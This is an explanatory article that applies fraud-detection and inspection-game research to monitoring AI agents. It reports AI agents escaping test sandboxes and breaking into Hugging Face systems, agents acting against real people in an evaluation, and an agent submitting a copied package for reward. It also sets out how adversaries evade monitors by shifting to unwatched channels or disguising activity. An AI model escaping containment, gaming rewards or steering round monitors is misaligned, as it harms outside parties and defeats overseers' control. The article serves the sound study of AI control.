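# When adversaries move to what a monitor does not watch: fraud-detection lessons for AI control

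## What a monitor watches and what it leaves out

A monitor is a person, rule or model that reviews activity and flags what looks harmful. Banks use monitors to find fraud and money laundering in payments. AI companies use them to oversee AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A channel is a route through which an actor can cause an effect, such as a payment method, a type of action or a kind of output. Every monitor reviews some channels and leaves out others. Even an excellent monitor misses harm that comes through a channel it doesn't review, and an adversary who knows which channels it reviews has a reason to use the others. Banks, card companies and tax authorities have dealt with this problem for decades. Although an AI agent is not a fraudster, their record is worth studying closely because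 the people who oversee AI agents have had the problem for just a few years.

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to neglect its anti-money-laundering program. Its automated monitoring excluded all domestic transfers over the automated clearinghouse (the electronic network that carries payroll deposits and bill payments), most checks, and many other transaction types. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank from 2019 to 2023. That total doesn't measure how much was laundered through unmonitored transactions, because the largest network, which moved over $470 million,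 relied on large cash deposits at the bank's branches.

The AI case dates from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated computers during internal tests of hacking ability and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already used monitors to read its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it ran none of them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI's investigators had by then used their knowledge of the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this sort of behavior.

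### AI control, and what there is to read

AI control refers to safety measures intended to hold even if the AI system works against its supervisors. It is a backup for alignment, the attempt to build systems that want what their developers intend, in case that attempt has failed without anyone noticing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee good behavior, and describe monitors that block harmful actions in time as a core safeguard. Other control measures undo a suspicious action or have the model try again. In 25 interviews for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), experts disagreed over whether watching actions and adding such safeguards will be enough to prevent harm, or whether developers also need stronger evidence beforehand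 that the model is aligned.

The most basic thing for a monitor to read is the agent's tool calls, which include the commands it runs, the files it changes, the requests it sends and what comes back. Individual calls can look harmless, which is a reason to review whole sequences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company added sequence-level monitoring after a long-running model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured.

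Outputs, the answers or code that the agent hands over, are easier to check but less informative. OpenAI's investigators found one agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but instead obtained the original and submitted a copy. It received a high reward, and a reviewer who saw only the submission would have thought the agent had done the task well.

Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, in text called the chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read this text do better in practical settings than monitors that see only actions. But the text is not a complete record of intent, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and AISI, acknowledges that some misbehavior goes unnoticed. The advantage may also shrink. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*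 (2026) concludes, from two proxies it acknowledges are imperfect, that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

A network computes numbers, called activations, on its way to each word of text. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can score them for signs of trouble. Probes matter more if future models do their reasoning internally and stop writing it down. The experts in AISI's interviews also disagreed about that prospect.

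Network and system logs record logins, connections and permission changes, and they don't depend on the model's own account of what it did. A log-based alert about unusual identity-related requests prompted OpenAI's investigation on July 19. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face also credited infrastructure-level anomaly detection. But OpenAI's alert came late, since its agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16. AISI considers messages between agents worth reading too, and in this incident agents with separate tasks had been trading discoveries for weeks.

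What a monitor reads is a separate choice from where it runs. Coverage is the share of activity in a channel that a monitor reviews. OpenAI's reasoning monitors reviewed a large share of coding work but none of the hacking tests.

### From a transaction to a confirmed label

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com (2021), describes how a company like theirs handles a possible fraud, such as a hotel room booked online with a stolen card. A machine-learning model scores the booking using data such as the purchase itself, the browsing that led to it and the history of the account. A decision system combines that score with rules that investigators have written by hand, then lets the booking through, asks for more verification, blocks it, or opens a case for a human investigator. The investigator gathers evidence and decides whether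 the booking was fraudulent. If it was, the investigator cancels the order or blocks the user, and may write a new rule to stop similar attempts. Whether or not the booking was fraudulent, the finding becomes a label used to train the next version of the model.

If a fraudulent booking goes through without an alert, the company may still hear about it from the card issuer, though it learns of far from all misses this way. Investigators have time for a limited number of cases, and too many false alarms wear them out, so the system must send them only a selection. When the system blocks a booking, the issuer has nothing to report, so the company does not learn whether the block was right. The model therefore learns from a sample that earlier models and rules helped to pick, which Tax and colleagues call selection bias. One partial remedy is to occasionally send investigators a case whose classification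 is uncertain.

Anti-money-laundering monitoring follows the same order. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024) describes software that checks transactions against a set of rules called scenarios. A match produces an alert. An analyst then decides whether the transaction was suspicious and whether to escalate it for investigation or for a report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit.

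AI companies have built something similar for the agents that work inside them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers the general pattern, in which a separate AI model reads transcripts and human reviewers judge what it flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) names the stages at one company. Side by side with the hotel booking, they look like this:

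| Stage | Online card fraud | AI agent inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Purchase, browsing and account data | Transcript of actions, often with written reasoning |
| First score | Machine-learning model | Activation probe, then a model that reviews the transcript |
| Alert | Decision system applies the score and hand-written rules | An investigating agent and further automated checks |
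| Human | Fraud investigator | Reviewer or security staff |
| Response | Cancel, block, write a new rule | Pause or stop the run, investigate |
| Confirmation | Investigator's finding or card issuer's notice | Reviewer's judgment |

The resemblance is weakest in the last row. Cardholders can spot fraud on their bills, but AI developers have no comparable way to learn that an agent has quietly spoiled a piece of safety research. Because they lack confirmed cases, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI's researchers are not satisfied with the published results. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any human sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees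 had flagged on their own, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

The booking site can also refuse a purchase on the spot, whereas the monitoring that GovAI examined is offline, meaning it reviews actions after the agent has carried them out. OpenAI has a tool that checks certain actions before they run, and since the incident it has connected its reasoning monitors to a pager. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who get a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

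### Harm nobody reviewed and harm nobody flagged

A monitor can miss harm because it never reviewed the activity, or because it reviewed the activity and did not flag it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say an outside evaluator should check both coverage, meaning whether monitors are running in every setting where the company uses its agents, and capability, meaning whether those monitors would notice a rogue agent.

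TD Bank failed to monitor some transactions and filed incomplete reports on others. Its automated system did not review the clearinghouse transfers. The largest laundering network deposited cash in front of tellers, and the bank filed the reports that US law requires for cash transactions above $10,000. But in more than 500 of those reports, covering over $400 million, it failed to name the man who was making the deposits in person. He had given employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

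The two problems need different remedies. A better fraud model would not have caught transfers that never reached a model, and extending the software to every check in the country would not have put the right name on those forms. Feeding synthetic attacks to a monitor estimates its detection rate, which is the share of harmful activity it flags among the harmful activity it reviews. This test doesn't measure how much of the company's work the monitor covers, so a monitor can score very well while running on only a small part of it. This is presumably why GovAI's first recommendation is that companies publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor.

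Organizations can also fail to act on the alerts they receive. Before the failures in the 2024 case, TD Bank's system had produced numerous alerts about a Florida attorney's Ponzi scheme, but the bank still failed to report about $900 million of suspicious activity in time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet against the rules in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on June 27, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders who handled the July 5 security response did not know what those agents had been doing.

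### The coverage formula

These quantities fit into one line:

P(caught) = Σ w × c × d

The sum is over all channels, where w is the share of attacks that use a channel, c is the channel's coverage and d is the detection rate there. "Caught" here means flagged. To count only attacks that someone acted on in time, each term needs another factor for the share of flags that survive later filters and human review.

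Take two channels. The monitor reviews everything in one of them and flags 90% of the harm it sees, and nobody watches the other. With 95% of attacks in the watched channel, the chance of catching an attack is

0.95 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855

or 85.5%. Now let attackers move until half of all attacks go through the unwatched channel. The sum becomes 0.5 × 1 × 0.9, which is 45%. Nobody has touched the monitor. It has the same coverage of its channel and would get the same 90% on a test with synthetic attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks it now flags 450 where it used to flag 855, and a manager who sees only the flags could easily conclude that there is less crime about.

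Improving the monitor hardly helps at this point. Even a perfect detection rate would raise the total only to 50%, because the total can't exceed the share of attacks that someone reviews. Covering half of the second channel at the same 90% detection rate would add 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 22.5 percentage points, and bring the total to 67.5%.

The formula is easy to misapply because c has to describe the activity that attackers use. TD Bank monitored about 8% of its transaction volume, but that does not mean it monitored 8% of the laundering, since launderers do not spread their money evenly across transaction types. If a monitor covers half of a channel and the harm is concentrated in the other half, the sum should treat the two halves as separate channels.

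Treating w as fixed is a bigger mistake. The defender sets c and can raise d with effort, but the attackers set w, and they may do so after looking at c. If attacks are split evenly between two unwatched channels, a defender who puts the 90% monitor on one expects to catch 45% of attacks. If attackers notice and leave only a fifth of their attempts on that channel, the monitor catches 18%. The defender's estimate was too high because it combined the new c with the old w.

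The riskiest behavior can also occur where monitoring is thinnest without an adversary choosing to put it there. OpenAI placed its agents in an unmonitored test, gave them hacking tasks, and deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI also had an incident during a hacking evaluation, in which agents went outside their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring of evaluations as one of three changes AISI promised to make before resuming the riskiest ones.

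There are signs that money launderers responded to gaps in TD Bank's monitoring. Employees wrote to one another that the bank was an "easy target", and the Justice Department concluded that it had become the "bank of choice" for multiple laundering organizations. Within the wider banking system, TD Bank was a poorly monitored channel, and laundering concentrated there. But this is a prosecutor's description rather than a measurement, and some of the launderers may have been drawn more by staff who took gift cards than by the gaps in the software.

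## Why a watched adversary changes channel

The shares w in the coverage formula combine many decisions about where to attack. A model of one such decision explains much of how the shares shift when a defender changes the monitoring.

Suppose a successful attack through channel i is worth V_i to the adversary, while an attack that the monitor catches costs the adversary F. The monitor catches an attack with probability p_i, which is the channel's coverage multiplied by the detection rate there. The adversary's average payoff is then

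V_i − p_i(V_i + F)

because a detected attack loses the prize and brings the penalty as well. An adversary who knows all these numbers uses whichever channel pays best, and does nothing if every payoff is below zero. The payoff reaches zero when p_i = V_i/(V_i + F). If the penalty equals the prize, the monitor has to catch half of all attacks to make them pointless. If the penalty is nine times the prize, one in ten is enough, though only against somebody who has that much to lose, which is one of the doubts about applying the model to AI agents.

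### One monitor and three channels

In an example with invented numbers, a fraudster can use stolen cards, bank transfers or false refund claims. A successful attempt gains the fraudster 100 with cards, 80 with transfers and 40 with refunds, and a detected attempt loses the fraudster 100 in any channel. The defender has one monitor, which can review only one channel at a time and catches 90% of the fraud in that channel. If the monitor splits its time, its catch rate in each channel falls in proportion, so spending a third of its time on refunds catches 30% of refund fraud.

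If the monitor watches only cards, the fraudster loses an average of 80 per attempt at card fraud, and so switches to transfers and makes 80 per attempt without being caught. If the monitor splits its time equally between cards and transfers, the fraudster goes back to cards and makes an average of 40 per attempt.

| Split of the monitor's time | Cards | Transfers | Refunds | Fraudster's best payoff |
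|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on cards | −80 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Equal time | 40 | 26 | −2 | 40 |
| Equal payoffs | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 |

Splitting time equally wastes some effort on refunds, which the fraudster didn't want to use. The defender does best by making all the channels pay the same. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) give a procedure for this in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, written with police patrols and air marshals in mind. The defender starts with cards, the most valuable channel, and adds 0.1 of detection, which is enough that card fraud pays no more than transfer fraud. The defender then raises detection on both until they pay only 40, the same as refunds, which brings total detection to about 0.52. The rest is spread over all three channels so that their payoffs stay equal. The monitor ends up catching about 41%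 of card fraud, 34% of transfer fraud and 15% of refund fraud, and the fraudster makes about 18.7 on any channel.

A defender with only 0.5 of coverage in total should leave refunds unwatched, because the fraudster can still make more than 40 elsewhere. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that extra coverage on a target the attacker doesn't want changes neither side's result. Leaving a channel unwatched is therefore a mistake only when the fraudster can make more there than anywhere else.

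No split of the 0.9 in monitoring stops the fraud altogether, because pushing all the payoffs down to zero takes 0.50 on cards, 0.44 on transfers and 0.29 on refunds, about 1.23 in total. To stop it, the defender needs either a third more monitoring or a penalty of about 165 instead of 100.

When all the channels pay the same, the fraudster has no reason to prefer one, but the defender would much rather face card fraud, where the monitor catches 41%, than refund fraud, where it catches 15%. Theorists usually assume that an attacker who is indifferent between channels will choose the one the defender prefers. The defender can often bring this about by slightly reducing monitoring on the channel where an attack would do the least damage.

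### Switching costs and wrong beliefs

The example so far assumes that changing channel costs the fraudster nothing. In practice, a new channel may need new tools and new accomplices, and the first few attempts may fail. Suppose the monitor stays on cards, and it costs the fraudster 50 to start using transfers and 5 to start using refunds. After those costs, refunds pay 35 and transfers pay 30, so the fraud moves to refunds, the least valuable channel, because they are the easiest to reach.

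Switching costs also reduce the monitoring needed for deterrence. If either move costs 30, the defender still needs 0.5 on cards but only 0.28 on transfers and 0.07 on refunds, for a total of 0.85, which one monitor can supply. But this deters only people who currently work with cards. Someone who already works with transfers has no switching cost and would still make 30 per attempt.

Adversaries may also be wrong about the monitor, and whether they are deterred depends on the chance of detection they believe in, not the actual chance. If the defender secretly puts the monitor on cards, it catches 90% of the fraudsters until they find out and move to transfers, after which it catches none. A secret monitor's results in its first month are therefore a poor predictor of its results in its second year.

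A cautious defender plans for a well-informed adversary. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, a study of how security teams choose which alerts to investigate, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) assume an attacker who can see every open alert and knows the team's policy. They justify this by arguing that when one side's gain is the other's loss, an attacker who knows less can only leave the defender better off.

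### Committing first

Game theorists have studied this contest since the 1960s, when they were working on arms control (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). An inspector with a limited number of visits checks whether another party, the inspectee, is following the rules. Avenhaus (2004) writes in *Applications of Inspection Games* that the inspector's first aim is deterrence. If deterrence fails, the inspector wants to detect the violation with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

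An inspectee who expects an inspection complies, and an inspector who expects compliance doesn't inspect. But without inspections, the inspectee gains by cheating, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no fixed pair of choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random, with some inspections and some violations.

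The inspector does better by committing to the odds in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works this out for an inspectee who can see when the inspector visits. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over three days, and the inspectee loses as much from a detected violation as it gains from a successful one. If the visit is equally likely on each day, waiting until it is over and then cheating is worth, on average, two thirds of a successful violation, while cheating on the first day is worth one third. Von Stengel's solution gives the first two days a one-quarter chance each and the last day a one-half chance. The extra weight on the last day counters displacement in time by making waiting and cheating on the first day worth the same, half a successful violation.

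If the inspector can commit to these odds, the inspectee follows the rules while any inspections remain and cheats after the last one. If the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, the odds don't depend on how many violations the inspectee is planning or has already got away with. This is useful because an inspector seldom knows what earlier inspections missed.

Security games apply the same idea to places. A defender with few resources and many targets chooses a probability of covering each target, and the attacker studies those probabilities before striking. This is a Stackelberg game, meaning a game in which one side commits first, and the fraud example is a small one. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a two-player example in which a player who commits to choosing between two moves by a coin toss has an average payoff of 2.5, compared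 with only 1 if both players move at the same time. Committing to a fixed move can hurt, because an opponent who hears "rock" announced in a game of rock, paper, scissors will play paper.

Los Angeles International Airport has used a program based on these games since August 2007 to randomize its road checkpoints and dog patrols, as Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The US Federal Air Marshal Service uses another to assign marshals to flights. Ten patrols can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, too many to handle individually, so Kiekintveld and colleagues track only the probability that each target is covered. Their experiments measure computing time and memory, so they don't show whether attackers stayed away.

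A defender may not know whether an attacker has studied its coverage. Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games this doesn't matter, because the best strategy against an attacker who has is also a best response to one who hasn't. They prove this for games in which a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

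The number of simultaneous attacks matters in the fraud example too. A fraudster who works all three channels at once, and can continue in the others after failing in one, makes about 56 in total when the payoffs are equal. The defender does better by putting 0.5 on cards, 0.4 on transfers and nothing on refunds, which reduces the fraudster's total to 48.

### When to be unpredictable

Random coverage helps only if the adversary can't see where the monitor is today. Suppose the defender moves the monitor at random in the proportions that equalize payoffs, watching cards on about 45% of days, but the fraudster can find out each morning where it is. The fraudster uses transfers on card days and makes 80, and uses cards on all other days and makes 100. The average is about 91, so the defender would do better to leave the monitor on cards. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure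 Networks* (2026) gives the general argument that once the attacker sees each day's draw, randomizing can't beat the best fixed arrangement.

Publishing a randomly drawn schedule has the same effect, since it then becomes a fixed schedule with uneven gaps. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) has separate test conditions for random audit dates that the auditor discloses and those the auditor withholds.

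Adversaries can also work out a schedule that nobody published. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment in which inspectors trying to stop vendors from selling hake varied how often and how predictably they visited markets. Where visits were frequent and predictable, vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination, because they had the most chances to learn the pattern. In the markets with predictable visits, the share of vendors selling the fish frozen, another way around enforcement, also rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

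Alert queues have a similar weakness. If a security team always works through its alerts in the same priority order, attackers can choose attacks whose alerts the team rarely reaches. Tong and colleagues therefore compute a randomized policy by having a simulated attacker and defender repeatedly find their best responses to each other. In case studies of fraud and network intrusion, the policy beat the alternatives in nearly all cases, including some where the attacker did not match its assumptions. But the attackers were simulated, so they could only do what the researchers had included in the model.

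Fixed inspection schedules are sometimes better than random ones. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who pays for inspections during a long project and ends the project on finding that the worker has shirked. Random inspections are cheaper if the worker's main task is to prevent a disaster. Shirking makes a disaster likely to end the project soon, so a shirker cares little about an inspection that is months away, whereas a constant chance of inspection means one could always come soon. Fixed dates work better if the main task is to achieve a breakthrough, because shirking delays the breakthrough and prolongs the project, so the shirker can expect to still be there on the next inspection date.

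Watching for fraud or sabotage is closer to preventing disasters, which favors random checks. But the best timing also depends on how precise the inspections are. If an inspection often misses evidence of shirking, a second one soon afterwards will probably miss it too. Ball and Knoepfle therefore find that very imprecise inspections should follow a fixed schedule, even when the task is to prevent a disaster. When inspections are fairly precise, the best plan is to wait for a set period after each one and then inspect at a random time.

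Concentrated coverage can also make sense when people can't easily move. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that short bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data. Suppose drivers on three roads slow down only if the chance of a ticket is at least 0.5, and the police have a total chance of 0.9 to divide among the roads. A chance of 0.3 on each road slows nobody, but 0.5 on one road slows everyone on it, as long as they have no other way to get to work. That condition fails for fraudsters who can switch from cards to transfers.

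People are also bad at acting randomly. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends letting a machine make the random choice, because guards fall into patterns when they choose for themselves. It also notes that staff scheduled for random times are idle for much of the day. Software monitors mostly avoid these problems, but the human reviewers who support them do not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists unannounced random spot checks as one possible timing for outside reviews of AI developers.

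### Disguise inside a watched channel

An adversary can also stay in the watched channel and make harmful activity look harmless. In the coverage formula, this lowers the detection rate d, whereas changing channel shifts the shares w. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was among the first papers to treat this kind of disguise as a game, using spam as its test case.

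The analysis starts with a standard filter that scores each word in an email as evidence for or against spam and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Changing anything the filter doesn't measure would be wasted effort. The filter's designer then works out what the spammer will do and estimates how likely each innocent-looking email is to be disguised spam.

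Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection with 481 spam messages. The standard filter missed 94 of them when they were unaltered. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while a filter designed to anticipate the additions missed 93. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the standard filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

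The anticipating filter recovered impressively, but it was given exact information about which changes the spammer could make and how much each one would reduce the spammer's gain. A defender who leaves a kind of disguise out of the model has no such protection against it. The contest also didn't settle when the researchers ran it for several rounds of added words. Words that made an email look innocent stopped working once the filter was retrained on the altered spam. The spammer then dropped them, which made them look innocent again, and the filter's performance swung between two levels.

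### When harm moves, shrinks or stops

The effect of tightening one channel depends mostly on the adversary's alternatives. A small increase in detection may not make the adversary switch. Raising detection on cards from zero to 0.05 cuts the payoff from 100 to 90, which still beats the 80 available from transfers, so the fraudster stays with cards and the monitor catches a few more attempts. Above 0.1, the fraudster moves to transfers if switching is free.

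Displacement is full when every adversary has another channel that pays more than the watched one and more than zero, after the cost of switching. Deterrence requires the watched channel to pay nothing and every alternative j to satisfy

p_j ≥ (V_j − s_j)/(V_j + F)

where s_j is the cost of moving there. Deterrence is thus a condition on all the channels within reach, and no amount of monitoring on cards alone can meet it while transfers pay.

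Partial displacement comes from differences between adversaries. Suppose the monitor is on cards again, and three card fraudsters would have to pay 10, 60 and 100 to move to either of the other channels. The first two move to transfers, and the third gives up. Differences in knowledge or in fear of the penalty would split them similarly. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2014) make the related argument that better checks on one line of a tax return achieve little if taxpayers can offset them on lines that are harder to verify.

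Even full displacement usually leaves adversaries worse off, since they had a reason to prefer the channel they left. A fraudster who moves from cards to transfers might make 80 instead of 100. But victims can still lose more after the move if a transfer fraud does more damage than a card fraud, so a defender should count losses as well as attempts.

Wrong beliefs about what is monitored can also help the defender. Fraudsters who hear about new monitoring on cards may suspect that it covers transfers too, and avoid both. Criminologists call this fall in harm outside the watched area a diffusion of benefits. It lasts until someone tries a transfer and finds that transfers aren't monitored.

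### Adversaries who make mistakes

The model would be of little use if it held only for adversaries who calculate their expected payoffs exactly, because few thieves do. Dalvi and colleagues call optimal play by the opponent "highly unrealistic" in their setting, and Korzhyk and colleagues concede that real attackers may not respond optimally.

Models of bounded rationality relax the assumption. In one common model, quantal response, the adversary chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the option's payoff and λ is how strongly the adversary responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and mistakes disappear as λ grows. The fraud example can be modeled this way with λ = 0.02 and an added option of giving up for a payoff of zero. When the monitor watches only cards, 59% of fraudsters choose transfers, 27% choose refunds, 12% give up and 2% still use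 cards. Their average gain is about 56, compared with 22 when the monitor spends equal time on each channel and 15 under the split that equalizes payoffs.

So the ranking of the three splits holds even with a good deal of sloppiness. But the defender can now do slightly better than the equalizing split by shifting some time from refunds to cards, where the same increase in detection costs a fraudster more. The 2% who stay put will also keep triggering alerts on the card monitor, which could give the impression that the problem is still card fraud.

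The defender's own mistakes may matter more. The equalizing split depends on knowing what each channel is worth to the adversary. Suppose refund fraud is worth 80, but the defender believes it is worth 40. The monitor then catches only 15% of it, and a fraudster who notices makes about 53 per attempt. Equal time on each channel would have held the fraudster to 40. Korzhyk and colleagues mention that strategies designed for imperfect attackers also hold up better against errors in the defender's estimates. A defender who is unsure of the values therefore has reason to stay closer to an even split than the calculated one.

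## Where payment fraud went when one route was secured

Payment cards provide a real example to set beside the imaginary fraudster who chose between cards, transfers and refunds. One country after another made card payments in shops much harder to fake but left online card payments almost unchanged. Europe later tightened security for online card payments too, and most of the money that payment fraudsters take there now goes by bank transfer.

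Fraud statistics give either losses, in money, or rates, as a share of spending. Rates are usually in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so at 10 basis points fraudsters take $1 of every $1,000 spent. Losses and rates can move in opposite directions. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, reports that losses on British cards rose 55% between 2010 and 2017, from £365.2 million to £566.0 million. But card spending grew faster, so the fraud rate fell from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points.

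### What a chip checks

A card's magnetic stripe holds a verification code that never changes, so a thief can copy the stripe onto another card that the bank will have trouble telling from the original. Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that a chip generates a new code for every payment, so a thief who records one payment can't reuse its code for the next. This stops counterfeit cards wherever the terminal reads the chip.

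Many countries introduced PINs for shop payments at the same time as chip cards. The chip shows that the card is genuine, while the PIN shows that the person holding it is probably its owner. A stolen card still has a working chip, so a fall in stolen-card fraud after the change is mostly evidence about the effect of PINs.

Neither protects a purchase made online, by phone or by mail, where the buyer only supplies the numbers printed on the card. The industry calls these card-not-present payments, referred to here as remote payments. Banks also left a gap by keeping the magnetic stripe on chip cards so that the cards would work in older terminals. A thief could copy the stripe in a country with chips and use the counterfeit card in a country without them.

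### Fraud before and after chips

British banks began issuing chip-and-PIN cards nationwide in October 2003 and had almost finished by 2006. *Fees, Fraud and Regulation* (Hayashi and Sullivan, 2013) reports that losses on remote payments then rose from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008. Counterfeit losses also rose, from £97 million to £170 million, which is surprising because chips are best at preventing that type of fraud.

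Counterfeiters had gone abroad. King (2012), in *Chip-and-PIN*, reports that counterfeit losses within the UK fell from £46 million in 2006 to £17 million in 2010, while criminals used copies of British cards in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe. As those countries adopted chips, the foreign losses fell too. By 2025, counterfeit fraud on British cards cost only £4.7 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

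Other early adopters had a similar experience. The figures below are changes in losses. They come from King, except the British figure for remote payments, which comes from Hayashi and Sullivan.

| Country | Fraud that chips and PINs target | Remote payments |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Lost and stolen cards: down 61%, 2004–2010 | Up 79%, 2005–2008 |
| France | Domestic payments in person: down over 35%, 2004–2009 | From 25% of card losses in 2006 to almost 54% in 2009 |
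| Canada | Counterfeit, lost and stolen credit cards: down 30%, 2008–2010 | Credit cards: up 37%, 2008–2010 |
| Australia | Counterfeit cards: down about 15%, 2008–2010 | Up nearly 70%, 2008–2010 |

The French figure for remote payments is the least informative kind in the table because it is a share of losses, which can rise when other fraud falls, even if remote fraud does not increase. In the UK, remote payments rose from 30% of card losses in 2004 to 62% in 2010, although remote losses were already falling by 2009.

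Fraud rates are available for France, though. In 2009, fraudsters took 0.01% of what people spent in person within France, 0.26% of domestic remote spending and 1.35% of remote spending across borders. France had used an older type of chip since the 1980s, so its figures reflect a switch to a better chip, and its fraud in shops was already low before the switch.

Total losses didn't fall much at first. In Canada, they fell 5%, from C$512 million in 2008 to C$485 million in 2010. British losses began to fall in 2005, but rose sharply in 2007 and 2008 before nearly halving by 2011. Hayashi and Sullivan credit the spread of chips on the European mainland and 3-D Secure, a system that asks online buyers for a password or code. In surveys of British online merchants, 25% accepted it in 2007 and at least 59% in 2011.

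### The American exception

The United States switched to chip cards about a decade after the UK. From October 2015, a shop that hadn't installed a chip terminal became liable for counterfeit fraud that the terminal would have prevented. Many in the industry expected criminals to move online, as they seemed to have done elsewhere.

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, examined how fraud changed after the switch to chip cards in two briefings on non-prepaid debit cards. In the one on remote payments, published by the Kansas City Fed, she found no surge in fraud. On the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, the remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before the switch could have had much effect. Over the next two years the rate went up by under 2 basis points, and between 2017 and 2019 it gained a little over 2 more.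 Remote fraud therefore grew gradually after the switch, and no faster than before.

More surprisingly, the spread of chips did not bring a lasting fall in counterfeit fraud in shops on the same three American networks. Chips were used for less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 and nearly 90% of those on credit and ordinary debit cards in 2022. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) finds that the counterfeit rate on those networks was 9.0 basis points in 2015, 6.6 in 2017 and 9.1 in 2021. In Australia and France it was about 0.1. On the American networks that traditionally require a PIN, the rate fell from 3.2 to 1.7 between 2015 and 2021.

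Hayashi suspects that card skimming, in which criminals attach hidden readers to fuel pumps and cash machines, explains part of the rise after 2017. American cards still had magnetic stripes, and terminals could read the stripe when a chip didn't work. The new liability rule didn't apply to fuel stations until October 2020. Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards didn't need a PIN, and the fraud rate for lost and stolen cards on those networks rose from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points.

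She offers two explanations for why online fraud didn't surge. One is that criminals could still use counterfeit and stolen cards in shops, so they had little reason to move online. That fits the choice model, in which an adversary switches channels only when another pays better. The other is that American banks and merchants already had decent online defenses, because remote payments were a big business by 2015. Remote fraud rates were above 20 basis points in Australia until 2019 and in France until 2020, higher than in the United States. Both explanations fit the data, but we can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

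The result also depends on which cards one counts. Using Federal Reserve figures for all cards, including credit cards, King shows the remote rate rising from 15.5 basis points in 2015 to 18.7 in 2016 while the in-person rate fell from 12.2 to 9.3. This looks much more like the British pattern. But the all-card series covers only one year after the switch, whereas Hayashi's runs to 2021. Hayashi also had to assume that customers of the large banks in her data split their spending between shops and websites as everyone else did.

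### Did online fraud grow because online shopping did?

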